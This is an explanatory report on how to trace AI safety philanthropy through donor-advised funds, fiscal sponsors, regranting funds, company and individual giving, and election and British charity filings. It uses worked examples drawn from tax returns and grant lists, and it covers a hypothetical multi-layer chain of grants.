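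A pledge is weaker evidence of a grant than a reported payment. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic pledged $50 million to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation to support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local groups, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The foundation's tax return should eventually list the total each group received from all of the foundation's accounts. If a group's total is smaller than the grant Anthropic announced, that would be a reason to ask questions. A larger total would be consistent with the announcement but wouldn't prove that the money came from Anthropic's account.

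A recipient's acknowledgement is also good evidence of who gave, because the recipient normally gets a letter from the sponsor. But thank-you pages often leave out amounts and dates. The donor may also have given directly in one year and through a DAF in another. If a research group thanks a donor and a sponsor's return shows $400,000 for that group, the donor might have recommended all of it or only $10,000.

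The third kind of clue comes from private foundations, which have to list their gifts to DAF sponsors like any other grant. These filings are reliable evidence that the foundation's money reached the sponsor, but weak evidence about any later grant. Suppose a foundation gives a sponsor $5 million in June, and the sponsor gives $5 million to an AI safety group the same year. The match would be a strong hint if the sponsor had ten accounts, but large sponsors have many thousands, so it could easily be a coincidence.

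Founders Pledge's grants are harder to interpret because it makes grants from pooled funds and also passes on gifts from individual members. Kindora's *founders pledge inc* lists $538,000 to the AI Objectives Institute and $493,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, both labelled 2025 and given to "fund charitable activities". These entries don't show whether Founders Pledge staff or a member chose the recipients. Founders Pledge's published list of grants from the pooled funds might show this for some of them.

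### Transfers between sponsors

Daffy's largest grant in 2024 went to another DAF sponsor. Siviq lists grants of $3,345,997 to Fidelity's charitable gift fund and $1,000,000 to Silicon Valley Community Foundation. These two grants made up 11% of the $39.8 million Daffy granted that year.

Account holders can have ordinary reasons for these transfers, such as lower fees or combining two accounts, but a transfer makes the money much harder to follow. Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported CAIS in the same year it received $1 million from Daffy, and the filings can't show whether any of that money went to CAIS.

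Transfers between sponsors also inflate totals. If $1 million goes from a donor to Daffy, then to Fidelity and then to a research group, the two sponsors report $2 million in grants between them, and each of the three organisations reports $1 million in contributions. Totals of sponsors' grants therefore need to exclude payments to other sponsors, and field-wide totals need a similar correction for other intermediaries.

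Regranting charities cause the same problem. Daffy gave $220,030 in 2024 to Manifold for Charity, which regrants donations and gave CAIS $190,000 that year. Some of the same dollars could be in both figures. An index of CAIS's funders would show only Manifold's payment, leaving out both Daffy and its account holders.

### Anthropic's share sale and its staff's giving

Much more money for AI safety could soon pass through donor-advised funds. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the company, its founders and its employees have all promised to give away large amounts of stock.

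| Giver | Approximate value | What is known of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, an LLC |
| Employees, with the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | DAF sponsors such as Daffy, at least in part |
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | No vehicle announced |

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Canelakes and Pollard, 2026) gives the values, which change with the share price. Only part of the money will go to AI safety, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. But 1% of the employee money would be $760 million, about twice what Good Ventures spent on all its causes in the year to June 2024.

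The employee programme is the part most likely to involve DAFs. About half of Anthropic's staff take part, and the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. The company matches with non-voting Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally convert to voting stock when a holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party.

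Daffy's 2024 return may show early examples of gifts like these. Siviq's copy lists 11 contributions of closely held stock (shares in companies with few owners and no public market) worth $23,289,385. The "other securities" on Daffy's year-end balance sheet had exactly the same value, so Daffy probably hadn't sold the shares yet. Some of them could have been Anthropic's, but Siviq's copy doesn't include the companies' names.

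Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Suppose one of them gives shares to a calendar-year sponsor in May 2027 and recommends a grant to a research group in February 2028. If the sponsor takes the full filing extension, the gift should appear in the sponsor's reported totals by about February 2029, and the grant about a year later. The employee could wait much longer to recommend a grant, since DAFs have no annual payout requirement.

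The founders' pledges of 80% of their equity are less certain. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on amounts, timing or recipients. Restrictions on selling their shares can last until November 2027, although some shares may become available about six months earlier.

Their choice between private foundations, DAFs and LLCs will decide how much outsiders can learn about tens of billions of dollars.

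Anthropic has chosen an LLC for its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that an LLC makes it easier to combine different forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. The company has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. A reader could still learn about some of the fund's grants from recipients or from Anthropic's announcements.

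Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. They have not disclosed which nonprofit. If it is a private foundation, its return should name them and might list the Anthropic shares, but a public charity's return would probably reveal neither. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025 is the obvious place to start, followed by the next year's.

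Securities filings can fill some of these gaps. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits to Anthropic's registration include a contract on donation matching and two proxies that let its chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by charities. A proxy should identify the shareholder, so these documents may reveal two charitable owners of Anthropic stock well before any tax return does.

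### The rules on DAFs and the case for more disclosure

Congress wrote the main federal rules for DAFs in 2006. A sponsor owes a tax if it makes a DAF grant to an individual, and donors can't use their accounts to buy themselves significant benefits. In 2021, Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to encourage faster payouts, but Congress didn't pass it. The Treasury proposed more detailed rules in November 2023, mainly on which accounts count as DAFs and which grants are taxable. The proposed rules would not have required sponsors to publish each account's grants.

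Supporters of account-level reporting point out that a donor gets the tax deduction when the money enters the account, but the public benefits only when a working charity receives it. Sponsors often answer that their accounts pay out faster than foundations do. Daffy's grants in 2024, for example, equalled 29% of its assets at the start of the year, or 26% without the transfers to Fidelity and Silicon Valley. Both figures are far above the 5% that a private foundation must distribute. But a sponsor's average can be high even if many of its accounts paid out nothing, and Schedule D has no figures that would show whether this happened.

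A foundation can also make a grant to a DAF sponsor, count it towards its required payout, and later recommend grants from the fund that no tax return links to the foundation. A donor could use this route to influence AI policy without public attention. That should worry people who rely on the recipients' advice, especially if the donor owns shares in an AI company.

The strongest reason against naming account holders is that publishing each account's grants would reveal many people's religion and politics, including those of donors who gave modest amounts. Daffy's grant list, for example, includes churches, Muslim charities, Planned Parenthood, and both Israeli and Palestinian relief groups. Opponents can also point out that the sponsor legally owns the money, and that a donor who dislikes publicity could switch to an LLC and disclose even less.

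As a compromise, sponsors could publish each account's grants under a code number. Researchers could then see which accounts were idle and remove transfers from their totals. This would protect small donors fairly well, but not a large donor who had announced even a few grants. For instance, if the San Francisco Foundation published coded accounts, anyone could probably identify Anthropic's account from its four announced recipients and then see the rest of its grants.

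A high threshold seems better for AI safety. A rule requiring disclosure of the account holder's name only for grants above $1 million, for example, would exempt nearly all of Daffy's donors but still cover the gifts most able to change what a research group works on. Groups that test AI companies' models or advise governments don't need to wait for Congress. They can make permission to publish the donor's name a condition of accepting a large DAF grant.

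## Tracing grants through fiscal sponsors and regranting funds

A donor who pays a fiscal sponsor knows which project the money is for, while a donor to a regranting fund lets the fund's managers choose. On a tax return, each payment appears as a single line naming a charity that may not do the work itself. A reader can often find the project behind a sponsored grant, but can rarely match a gift to a regranting fund with the grants the fund later made.

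### Finding the project behind a fiscal sponsor

Three payments in Good Ventures' return for July 2022 to June 2023 went to charities that were hosting someone else's project. The funder's published grant records help trace all three, though some better than others.

| Recipient on the return | Stated purpose | Amount | Published grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Epoch's work on AI-related topics | $1,960,000 | $1,960,000 to Epoch |
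| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Lightcone project and team | $500,000 | $4,500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, in two grants |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Work related to misalignment in language models | $463,693 | $463,693 to the Fund for Alignment Research |

Epoch's grant is the easy one to trace, because the purpose line names Epoch and the amounts are equal. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists Epoch as the organisation, so searching that field for Rethink Priorities would miss the grant. Searching only the return's fiscal year would also miss it, because that year began just after the June 2022 award date.

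The return doesn't name a project for the Players Philanthropy Fund payment, but the amount is unusual enough to identify one. Open Philanthropy's records list an 18-month grant of $463,693 for Ethan Perez's projects on misalignment in language models, with the Fund for Alignment Research as the recipient. The amounts match and the wording is almost identical, so there is little doubt that this is the same grant.

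Projects also change their names. Good Ventures describes an earlier grant of $425,800 to Perez's "Language Model Safety Fund", while Open Philanthropy describes a grant of the same size to the Fund for Alignment Research. Both pages mention his plan to hire four engineers, so they describe the same grant. Someone who combined the two sites' grant lists by recipient would count it twice.

The $500,000 on the return is certainly for Lightcone, but the amount doesn't match the grants listed by Open Philanthropy. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* describes two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, so the $500,000 could be one instalment or a separate grant. Searching for the sponsor doesn't show which, because the entries in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* are for CFAR's general support and a programme called SPARC, not for Lightcone.

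These steps work for most sponsored grants:

1. Look for a project's name in the purpose line.
2. Search the funder's published grants for the exact amount, including entries from the year before.
3. Search for the project and for words from the purpose line, as well as for the sponsor.
4. Check the sponsor's list of projects, if it has one. Endaoment's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, a page on a donation platform, links to that sponsor's list and asks donors to write the project's name in the purpose field.
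5. If several projects still fit, record the sponsor and leave the project blank.

The fifth step matters most with a large sponsor. This one has about 600 projects, in fields from disaster relief to documentary film, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*. Good Ventures also paid the sponsor $100,000 for a database of AI incidents. That amount is too round to identify a grant unless the description matches too.

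Totals for a sponsor can be misleading because they combine money for unrelated projects. Good Ventures paid Players Philanthropy Fund $1,476,463 in seven payments that year, but only $563,693 of it had a stated purpose related to AI. The largest payment, $788,000, was for starting new animal charities. Grantable's *Players Philanthropy Fund Inc* lists $38.2 million from 145 funders between 2023 and 2025, a total that doesn't show how much any one project received.

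Some funders' records name both the project and the legal recipient of the grant, so a reader can go straight to the right tax return. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* reproduces a Survival and Flourishing Fund entry for $600,000 that lists Jaan Tallinn as the source and Rethink Priorities as the "receiving charity".

### What the sponsor's own return adds

The sponsor's return is of limited help. Players Philanthropy Fund's return for 2024 describes its entire $53.9 million programme as "grants to qualified organizations", but only $31.6 million of that was grants. The other $22.3 million was the sponsor's own spending, including $15.7 million in management fees, $2.7 million in event fees and $1.4 million in travel.

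The likely reason is that the sponsor uses two legal arrangements, which the Fiscal Sponsor Directory calls Model A and Model C. Under Model A, the project is part of the sponsor, which pays the project's staff and bills directly, so there is no grant to list on Schedule I. Under Model C, the project is a separate organisation and the sponsor makes grants to it. A US project that receives more than $5,000 should then appear on Schedule I, but the same money appears twice in the filings, once when it goes to the sponsor and again when the sponsor grants it to the project.

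A project inside a sponsor can also give money away. Players Philanthropy Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a project's adviser can ask the sponsor to pay invoices, reimburse expenses or donate to other charities. A grant on the sponsor's Schedule I might have come from any of its projects or donor-advised funds.

The return's list of contractors includes DAO Foods International, a Toronto company that received $1.25 million for "nutrition investment and advocacy", which sounds more like a project's work than an office service. But the list covers only five of the 20 contractors that received more than $100,000.

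The sponsor's fee can explain small differences between a funder's figure and a project's own accounts. Players Philanthropy Fund charges 6% of deposits. If that rate applied to the $463,693, the fee was about $27,800 and the Fund for Alignment Research had about $435,900 to spend.

### Payments to regranting funds

Good Ventures made four payments in the same year to the two Effective Ventures charities, one British and one American. The charities host projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

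| Recipient | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures Foundation (Britain) | $1,500,000 and $650,000 | $2,150,000 |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,650,000 and $2,070,000 | $3,720,000 |
| Both | | $5,870,000 |

All four have the same stated purpose, "EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund". The first fund supports the effective altruism movement, and the second makes many of its grants for AI safety. The return doesn't divide the money between them. An even split would give the Long-Term Future Fund $2.9 million, but the true figure could be close to zero or to the full $5.87 million.

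Good Ventures also paid $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone. The infrastructure fund may have had a larger budget, so we can't infer from this payment that most of the joint money went to the Long-Term Future Fund.

Someone who knew the split still couldn't tell who finally received the money. The British charity publishes its accounts in Britain, so its onward grants may not appear in any US return. The American charity's Schedule I combines grants from all its programmes and doesn't name individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund's own list of grants is a better guide, though it doesn't show which donor paid for which grant.

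The charity's name doesn't show whether a payment was for regranting. The return also lists the Centre for Effective Altruism and its US arm at the same addresses as the two Effective Ventures charities, and the first two seem to be older names for the same organisations. Good Ventures made 28 payments under the four names, worth $49.0 million in total, or 15% of its cash grants for the year. They include $11.0 million for leases on two co-working spaces, $1.2 million for the careers service 80,000 Hours and $769,680 for AI policy work by Longview Philanthropy. Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor for some of these payments and a regranting fund for others, so a reader has to classify each one separately.

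### From Founders Pledge to Longview and its grantees

Longview has since set up its own US charity, which receives and makes grants. Longview Philanthropy describes it as separate from the British company of the same name. One of the US charity's funders is Founders Pledge, which runs donor-advised and pooled funds.

Kindora lists a $562,000 grant from Founders Pledge to Longview Philanthropy USA and labels it 2025. The label seems to run a year ahead, as Kindora's labels do for Good Ventures, since the revenue and assets in Kindora's *Founders Pledge* match ProPublica's figures for the year ending December 2024.

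The stated purpose is "fund charitable activities", as it is for all 50 Founders Pledge grants on Kindora's list. Some other Founders Pledge grants have more useful descriptions, such as $1.922 million to CFAR for "Lightcone infrastructure and coordination". Those probably come from earlier returns. Founders Pledge filed as a private foundation through 2023 and as a public charity for 2024, so it doesn't have to name its donors or foreign grantees in its newest return. This change reduced what the public can see in the same year that contributions to Founders Pledge rose from $34.5 million to $142.8 million.

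According to Siviq, Longview's US charity made these grants in 2024, the first year for which it filed a return:

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | AI governance in Europe | $219,000 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | General support | $116,285 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | AI governance in Europe | $51,000 |
| Pacific Forum International | US–China dialogue | $50,000 |
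| AI Objectives Institute | AI governance in Europe | $18,843 |
| Three unnamed organisations in Europe | General support | $892,714 |

The returns don't show which of these grants, if any, the Founders Pledge money paid for. Longview received $9,999,060 in contributions that year, and the $562,000 was less than 6% of that. Longview spent $1.3 million on grants and $1.9 million on its own advising, events and administration, and still had $6.7 million at the end of the year. Donors had restricted the use of only $421,686 of that. The returns also give no dates, so Founders Pledge may have paid Longview after Longview had made all its 2024 grants.

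Longview's grants to named US organisations total $455,128, so they can't account for the whole $562,000. At least $106,872 must have gone to the European groups or to Longview's own costs, or stayed in the bank.

Some researchers might prefer to divide the gift proportionally, crediting Founders Pledge with 5.6% of every Longview grant, including about $12,300 of the Rethink Priorities grant. This can be a reasonable way to share credit, but it is an accounting convention and doesn't show where the money went.

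Longview's newer grants make the problem worse. Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* has 15 grants worth $6.2 million with the label 2026. With the same one-year shift, they are probably from 2025, and some of the Founders Pledge money could have paid for these instead. Founders Pledge also gave directly to several of the same groups:

| Recipient | From Founders Pledge, 2024 | From Longview, 2024 | From Longview, probably 2025 |
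|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | $1,000,000 | None listed | $1,300,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $804,000 | $51,000 | None listed |
| MATS Research | $584,000 | None listed | $1,052,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | $18,843 | None listed |
| Rethink Priorities | $520,000 | $219,000 | $403,983 |
| METR, which evaluates AI models | $184,000 | None listed | $173,000 |

The direct grants are separate payments, so a total for RAND or MATS should include both columns. But adding the $562,000 to Longview's grants could count the same dollars twice.

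Kindora also lists a $1,096,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety that is missing from Grantable's list of the center's funders. If the center recorded the grant in 2024, it accounts for part of the income that had no identified source.

### Looking further up the chain

According to Grantable, Founders Pledge itself received $23.9 million from 26 grantmakers between 2020 and 2025, led by the donor-advised fund sponsors National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor's money could therefore pass from National Philanthropic Trust to Founders Pledge, then to Longview, then to Players Philanthropy Fund before it pays for a project. Each of the four charities would report the payment it made, or its spending on the project, as its own.

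Money can also move in both directions between two organisations. Effective Ventures' US charity gave Founders Pledge $1,032,271 for a climate fund in a year that Grantable labels 2022, and Founders Pledge gave Effective Ventures $510,000 in 2024. A diagram with only one arrow between each pair of organisations would omit one of these grants.

Longview's donor list is confidential, but its public-support schedule suggests that most of its money came through other charities. The schedule shows $99,846 in private gifts above the 2% limit of $200,154. The calculation used for BERI suggests that one private donor gave exactly $300,000. If the remaining $9.7 million also came from private donors, there must have been at least 49 others, each giving no more than the limit. Grants from DAF sponsors and other public charities, which the limit doesn't cover, are a simpler explanation. The $562,000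 Founders Pledge grant fits this explanation, because a private gift of that size would by itself have produced an excess of $361,846, more than the total reported.

### Recording a chain of grants

A spreadsheet with one row per transfer keeps these layers apart. Each row needs the payer, the legal recipient and its EIN, the sponsored project if there is one, the amount, the end of the payer's fiscal year, the exact purpose and the source. It also needs at least one of three marks:

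- **First gift:** the original donor pays out its own money. A private foundation counts as the original donor, so the founder's gifts to the foundation stay out of the spreadsheet.
- **Pass-through:** one intermediary pays another.
- **Final recipient:** the money reaches the group or sponsored project that will do the work.

A foundation's grant directly to a research group gets both the first-gift mark and the final-recipient mark. So does a grant to a fiscal sponsor if the project is part of the sponsor. If the sponsor makes a separate grant to the project, the foundation's grant gets only the first-gift mark, and the sponsor's grant gets the final-recipient mark.

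Some of the payments above would look like this:

| Transfer | Amount | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures to Rethink Priorities, for Epoch | $1,960,000 | First gift and final recipient |
| Good Ventures to Effective Ventures, for two regranting funds (four rows) | $5,870,000 | First gift |
| Founders Pledge to Longview | $562,000 | Pass-through |
| Longview to Horizon Institute | $116,285 | Final recipient |
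| Longview to Players Philanthropy Fund, project unknown | $51,000 | Unclear |
| Longview to three European organisations (three rows) | $892,714 | Unclear |

The last two entries are unclear because the payees may have passed the money on. Calculating totals with and without such rows is better than guessing. The list of first gifts will also be incomplete, since most DAF donors do not appear in any public return. When much of the money comes from DAFs, the total for final recipients is usually more useful than the total for first gifts.

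### How $10 million becomes $19 million

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million for AI safety. It pays $2 million directly to a laboratory and $8 million to a regranting fund, Fund A. Fund A gives $4 million to a policy institute and $3 million to a second regranting fund, Fund B, and keeps $1 million for its costs and reserves. Fund B gives $2 million to a fiscal sponsor for a project inside the sponsor and keeps the other $1 million.

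| Invented transfer | Amount | First gift | Pass-through | Final recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation to laboratory | $2 million | $2 million | | $2 million |
| Foundation to Fund A | $8 million | $8 million | | |
| Fund A to policy institute | $4 million | | | $4 million |
| Fund A to Fund B | $3 million | | $3 million | |
| Fund B to sponsor, for the project | $2 million | | | $2 million |
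| Total | $19 million | $10 million | $3 million | $8 million |

The filers reported all five payments correctly, but the payments add up to $19 million. The foundation gave only $10 million, and the groups doing the work received $8 million. The two funds kept the $2 million difference.

With the pass-through row removed, the total is still too high at $16 million because it includes both the $8 million paid to Fund A and the grants that money financed. The researcher has to choose one column, depending on whether they want to measure how much donors gave or how much the working groups received.

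The arrangement with the sponsor can change the figures again. If the project is a separate organisation and the sponsor passes on the money after taking a 6% fee, Fund B's payment to the sponsor becomes a pass-through, and the filings will show another payment of $1.88 million. The apparent total rises to $20.88 million, while the amount that reaches working groups falls to $7.88 million.

A delay between payments widens the gap between the columns. If Fund B doesn't pay the sponsor until the following year, the first year shows $10 million in first gifts and only $6 million reaching final recipients.

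## AI safety money that no charity return names

Charity returns list only grants paid by charities, foundations and other tax-exempt organisations. Much AI safety money comes from people and companies that don't file these returns, though other records sometimes cover it.

| Route | Other record | What that record usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from a privately owned LLC or other company | The giver's own grant list, if it publishes one | Grants the giver prefers to keep private |
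| Gift by an individual | The donor's list or the recipient's announcement | Date, and often the amount |
| Grant or contract from an AI company | The company's announcement; the recipient's total contract income | The size of each contract |
| Investment in a for-profit safety firm | Form D, a notice to the US securities regulator; company filings in Britain | Investors' names, on Form D |
| Grant from a foreign charity | Annual accounts in its own country | Individuals and small grants |
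| Political spending | Election and lobbying reports | Donors to advocacy groups |

Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) fall in between, since their returns list the grants they make but hide who funded them.

### Jaan Tallinn's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its recommended grants, with a "Source" column that names the person or organisation whose money it is. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Jaan Tallinn as the source of every grant, though he may not have paid them all from his own bank account.

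The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others. It tells applicants that it pays no grants itself (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), pays the grants that go to for-profit firms. SFC's template award letter, *Grant Funding Award*, describes the money as coming from Tallinn and passing through SFC. SFC files no Form 990 because it is a public benefit corporation, a taxable company with a social purpose in its charter.

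The legal recipient is therefore the best clue to whether a grant could appear in a giver's US return. These are five of the 2025 recommendations:

| Project | Legal recipient | Amount | What a giver's US return could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's technology and security centre | RAND Corporation | $1,022,000 | RAND's name, if a DAF paid |
| Medronho | Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor | $564,000 | Ashgro's name, if a DAF paid |
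| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | Epistea, a Czech association | $706,000 | Region and amount only, if a DAF paid |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | The same, a 501(c)(4) | $772,000 | Probably nothing |
| Metaculus | Metaculus, Inc., a company | $750,000 | Nothing, if SFC paid |

If Tallinn paid any of these grants directly, no grantmaker's charity return would include it. At least five of the year's recipients are companies, and their grants total $1.8 million, about 5% of the round.

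Even for the visible grants, the fund's list gives details that a DAF sponsor's return would omit. Ashgro was due to receive the funding for seven projects and half the funding for an eighth, which totaled about $1.6 million. A sponsor that paid all of this in one year would report a single figure for Ashgro.

Recipients don't always get the full amount recommended. Of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, $9.71 million depended on the recipients raising matching donations from other people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, had to raise a match for $1,392,000 of its recommended $1,607,000. If a return shows less than the recommended amount, the match could have fallen short.

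A group can also receive more than its final recommendation, because the fund makes some "speculation grants" before a round ends. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), for example, got a speculation grant of $433,911 but a final recommendation of $289,000, so the larger figure is the one to look for on a DAF sponsor's return. Seven groups received more than their final recommendation this way, by a total of $589,911, which matches the $0.59 million the fund reports.

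About 86% of the 2025 money was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The percentage is an estimate because the post sorted recipients based on their websites and gave each one or two causes.

### Grants through Tallinn's company

A larger hidden amount comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, which recommends grants outside the main rounds. The fund processes these grants through SFC, even when the recipient is a charity. The committee's 28 grants for 2024 total $16.6 million. They include $4 million to Mila, a Canadian AI institute, $1.2 million to a company working on an AI safety project, and a $200,000 "unconditional gift" to a writer. If SFC paid all 28, none of them appears on a giver's US charity return.

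About $10.2 million of this was in grants whose recipient or purpose clearly concerns AI. The committee also supported the messaging service Signal and the statistics site Our World in Data.

CAIS received two of them, for $1,000,000 and $300,000. The fund also recommended $1,146,000 for CAIS in its main 2024 round, though some of that may be included in the $1,050,540 that Silicon Valley Community Foundation reported. The earlier estimate that $6.9 million of CAIS's 2024 income had no identified source already counts the $1,000,000 grant as identified. If CAIS also received the other two amounts in 2024, the unexplained income falls to between $5.5 million and $6.5 million, depending on how much of the $1,146,000 the foundation's figure includes.

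SFC's payments can show up in the figures on a recipient's return, although the return won't name SFC. The public-support test on Schedule A treats SFC as a private donor, so the calculation used earlier for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative may show whether an SFC grant is consistent with those figures.

### When the source is someone else

Whether a grant appears on a charity return can depend on who funded it, as in a 2024 round for devices that could enforce limits on AI chips. Tallinn supplied $2.7 million for three companies, and the Future of Life Institute supplied $1,000,000 for universities, CAIS and Mila. The institute is a US nonprofit that files its own return, which should list its US grants by name and include its $23,000 for Mila in the regional totals. Tallinn's grants to the companies should not appear on any return.

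Dustin Moskovitz became a second source of money in 2026. His share of that year's main round totals about $29 million, but "Dustin Moskovitz" could mean the man himself, a donor-advised fund or the Good Ventures Foundation. If Good Ventures paid the grants after June 2026, they belong in its return for the year ending June 2027, which it can file as late as May 2028. That return would also have to give a date for the $306,000 grant to Apollo Research PBC, because the recipient is a company. If Moskovitz paid personally, the fund's list may remain the only public record of who gave the money.

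### AI companies and investors

An ordinary company's tax return is confidential, so grants by AI developers become public mainly when someone announces them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, named 11 recipients of AI Safety Fund grants in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients, which include Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, together received more than $5 million.

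OpenAI's nonprofit reported a $1 million grant to Meridian Prime for the same fund, but a direct payment from a company would not appear on a charity's return. A reader might therefore know who received the fund's money but not how much each company put in.

Contracts are harder to find than grants. If an AI company pays a nonprofit to test a model, the nonprofit normally reports the fee as programme service revenue on Form 990, separately from donations. The figure combines fees from all customers without naming them. It can still be a sign that a group that accepts no donations from AI companies earns money from them in another way.

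Investments in for-profit safety firms can show up in company filings. A US company that raises money privately often files Form D, which gives the amount raised and the names of its directors and officers. British companies have to file lists of shareholders. SFC's grants are "non-dilutive" (SFC gets no shares in return), so these records wouldn't reveal them.

### The Open Philanthropy Action Fund

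The Action Fund, Coefficient Giving's 501(c)(4) organisation, had revenue of $83.2 million in 2024. Kindora lists 29 grants worth $16.8 million from what it labels fiscal year 2025. Grantable has the same number and total for 2024, so Kindora's label is again a year ahead. Seven of the grants have a clear connection with AI:

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | General support | $2,948,728 |
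| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $400,000 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Cybersecurity bootcamp | $180,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | AI policy research in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 |
| Future Tech Insights | Public understanding of AI safety | $100,000 |
| Ashgro | AI safety community-building | $31,495 |
| Virtue AI | Competition prizes | $30,000 |
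| Total | | $3,800,223 |

AI therefore accounts for 23% of the listed grants, and ARI accounts for more than three quarters of the AI money. The largest listed grant, $6.4 million, went to a criminal justice group, so the Action Fund's total spending is a very poor measure of its support for AI policy.

The ARI figure of $2,948,728 probably differs from the cash ARI received in 2024. Open Philanthropy describes a $3,000,000 grant to ARI over two years. If the Action Fund promised one half immediately and the other after a year, discounting the second payment at about 3.5% would give the reported figure. This looks like present-value accounting, which can make a charity's Schedule I differ from its payments, though the actual instalments aren't public.

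The 29 grants also account for only 29% of the Action Fund's $58.6 million in expenses. The fund paid no salaries, so it must have spent the other $41.8 million on something else. Foreign grants are an obvious possibility. Kindora describes the recipients as entirely US-based, but Schedule I can't show that because it leaves out foreign recipients. The expense table in Part IX and the regional totals on Schedule F could show whether the fund made grants abroad.

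Kindora also calls the source a Form 990-PF, which could lead a reader to look for a public donor list that doesn't exist. The Action Fund received $288 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, according to ProPublica. Moskovitz and Tuna are directors and the most likely donors, but the public return doesn't confirm that they gave the money.

Searching by recipient can be just as frustrating. Impala lists one grant to ARI, the $2.9 million from the Action Fund, and puts ARI's 2024 budget at about $23,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the site may have mixed up two entities with similar names.

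A donor's own list of grants can show money that charity returns don't trace to its source. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had revenue of $3,577,153 in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two grants to it from Jaan Tallinn, $1,621,000 in the main 2024 round and $1,000,000 through the Initiative Committee. If the group received both grants that year, Tallinn supplied 73% of its revenue.

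### Election and lobbying records

Federal law bars 501(c)(3) charities from supporting candidates, so campaign money shouldn't be in their grant lists. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, based on an analysis shared with the news site Axios. Readers can check some of the figures against reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money.

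FEC reports are often more useful than tax returns. A super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited amounts for independent campaign spending, must name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. The reports include the date of each gift and the donor's employer, so a search by employer can find donors who work at an AI laboratory or research group, though people sometimes enter the same employer's name in different ways.

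Public filings can name an advocacy group without naming its donors. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), but Curi doesn't say how much each raised. The public can see who gave to the super PAC but generally not who gave to the 501(c)(4). If the 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the FEC report lists the 501(c)(4) as the donor. The 501(c)(4)'s Form 990 should list the payment on Schedule C, which covers political activity, but usually long after the election.

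A search for AI money will also find money for the other side of the argument. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give it a second $25 million but withdrew the offer. A total based on announced pledges would therefore include $25 million that does not appear in FEC reports.

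Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress that list the issues they lobbied on and the approximate cost. These reports can show whether a group lobbied on an AI bill, but not which donors paid for its work. Adding a group's lobbying costs to the grants it received would usually count the same money twice. For instance, the Action Fund's grantees may use its money for lobbying, according to Grantable.

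### What British accounts add

British charities publish annual accounts, which can name recipients that a US return would leave out. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* covers the year to June 2025. A trustee signed it in January 2026, almost four months before Good Ventures' extended filing deadline for the same year.

The charity made £13.4 million in grants. Its accounts name most of the institutions that received them, but give only totals for grants below £100,000 (£1.2 million), grants to "other Effective Altruism organisations" (£899,305) and grants to 224 individuals (£756,219).

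The figures for the previous year include £173,196 for the Alignment Research Center and £78,717 for the AI safety group FAR AI. They also include £12,129 left over from a workshop grant, which Conjecture, an AI company, paid back. Good Ventures' tax return gives only a total for grant money paid back to it.

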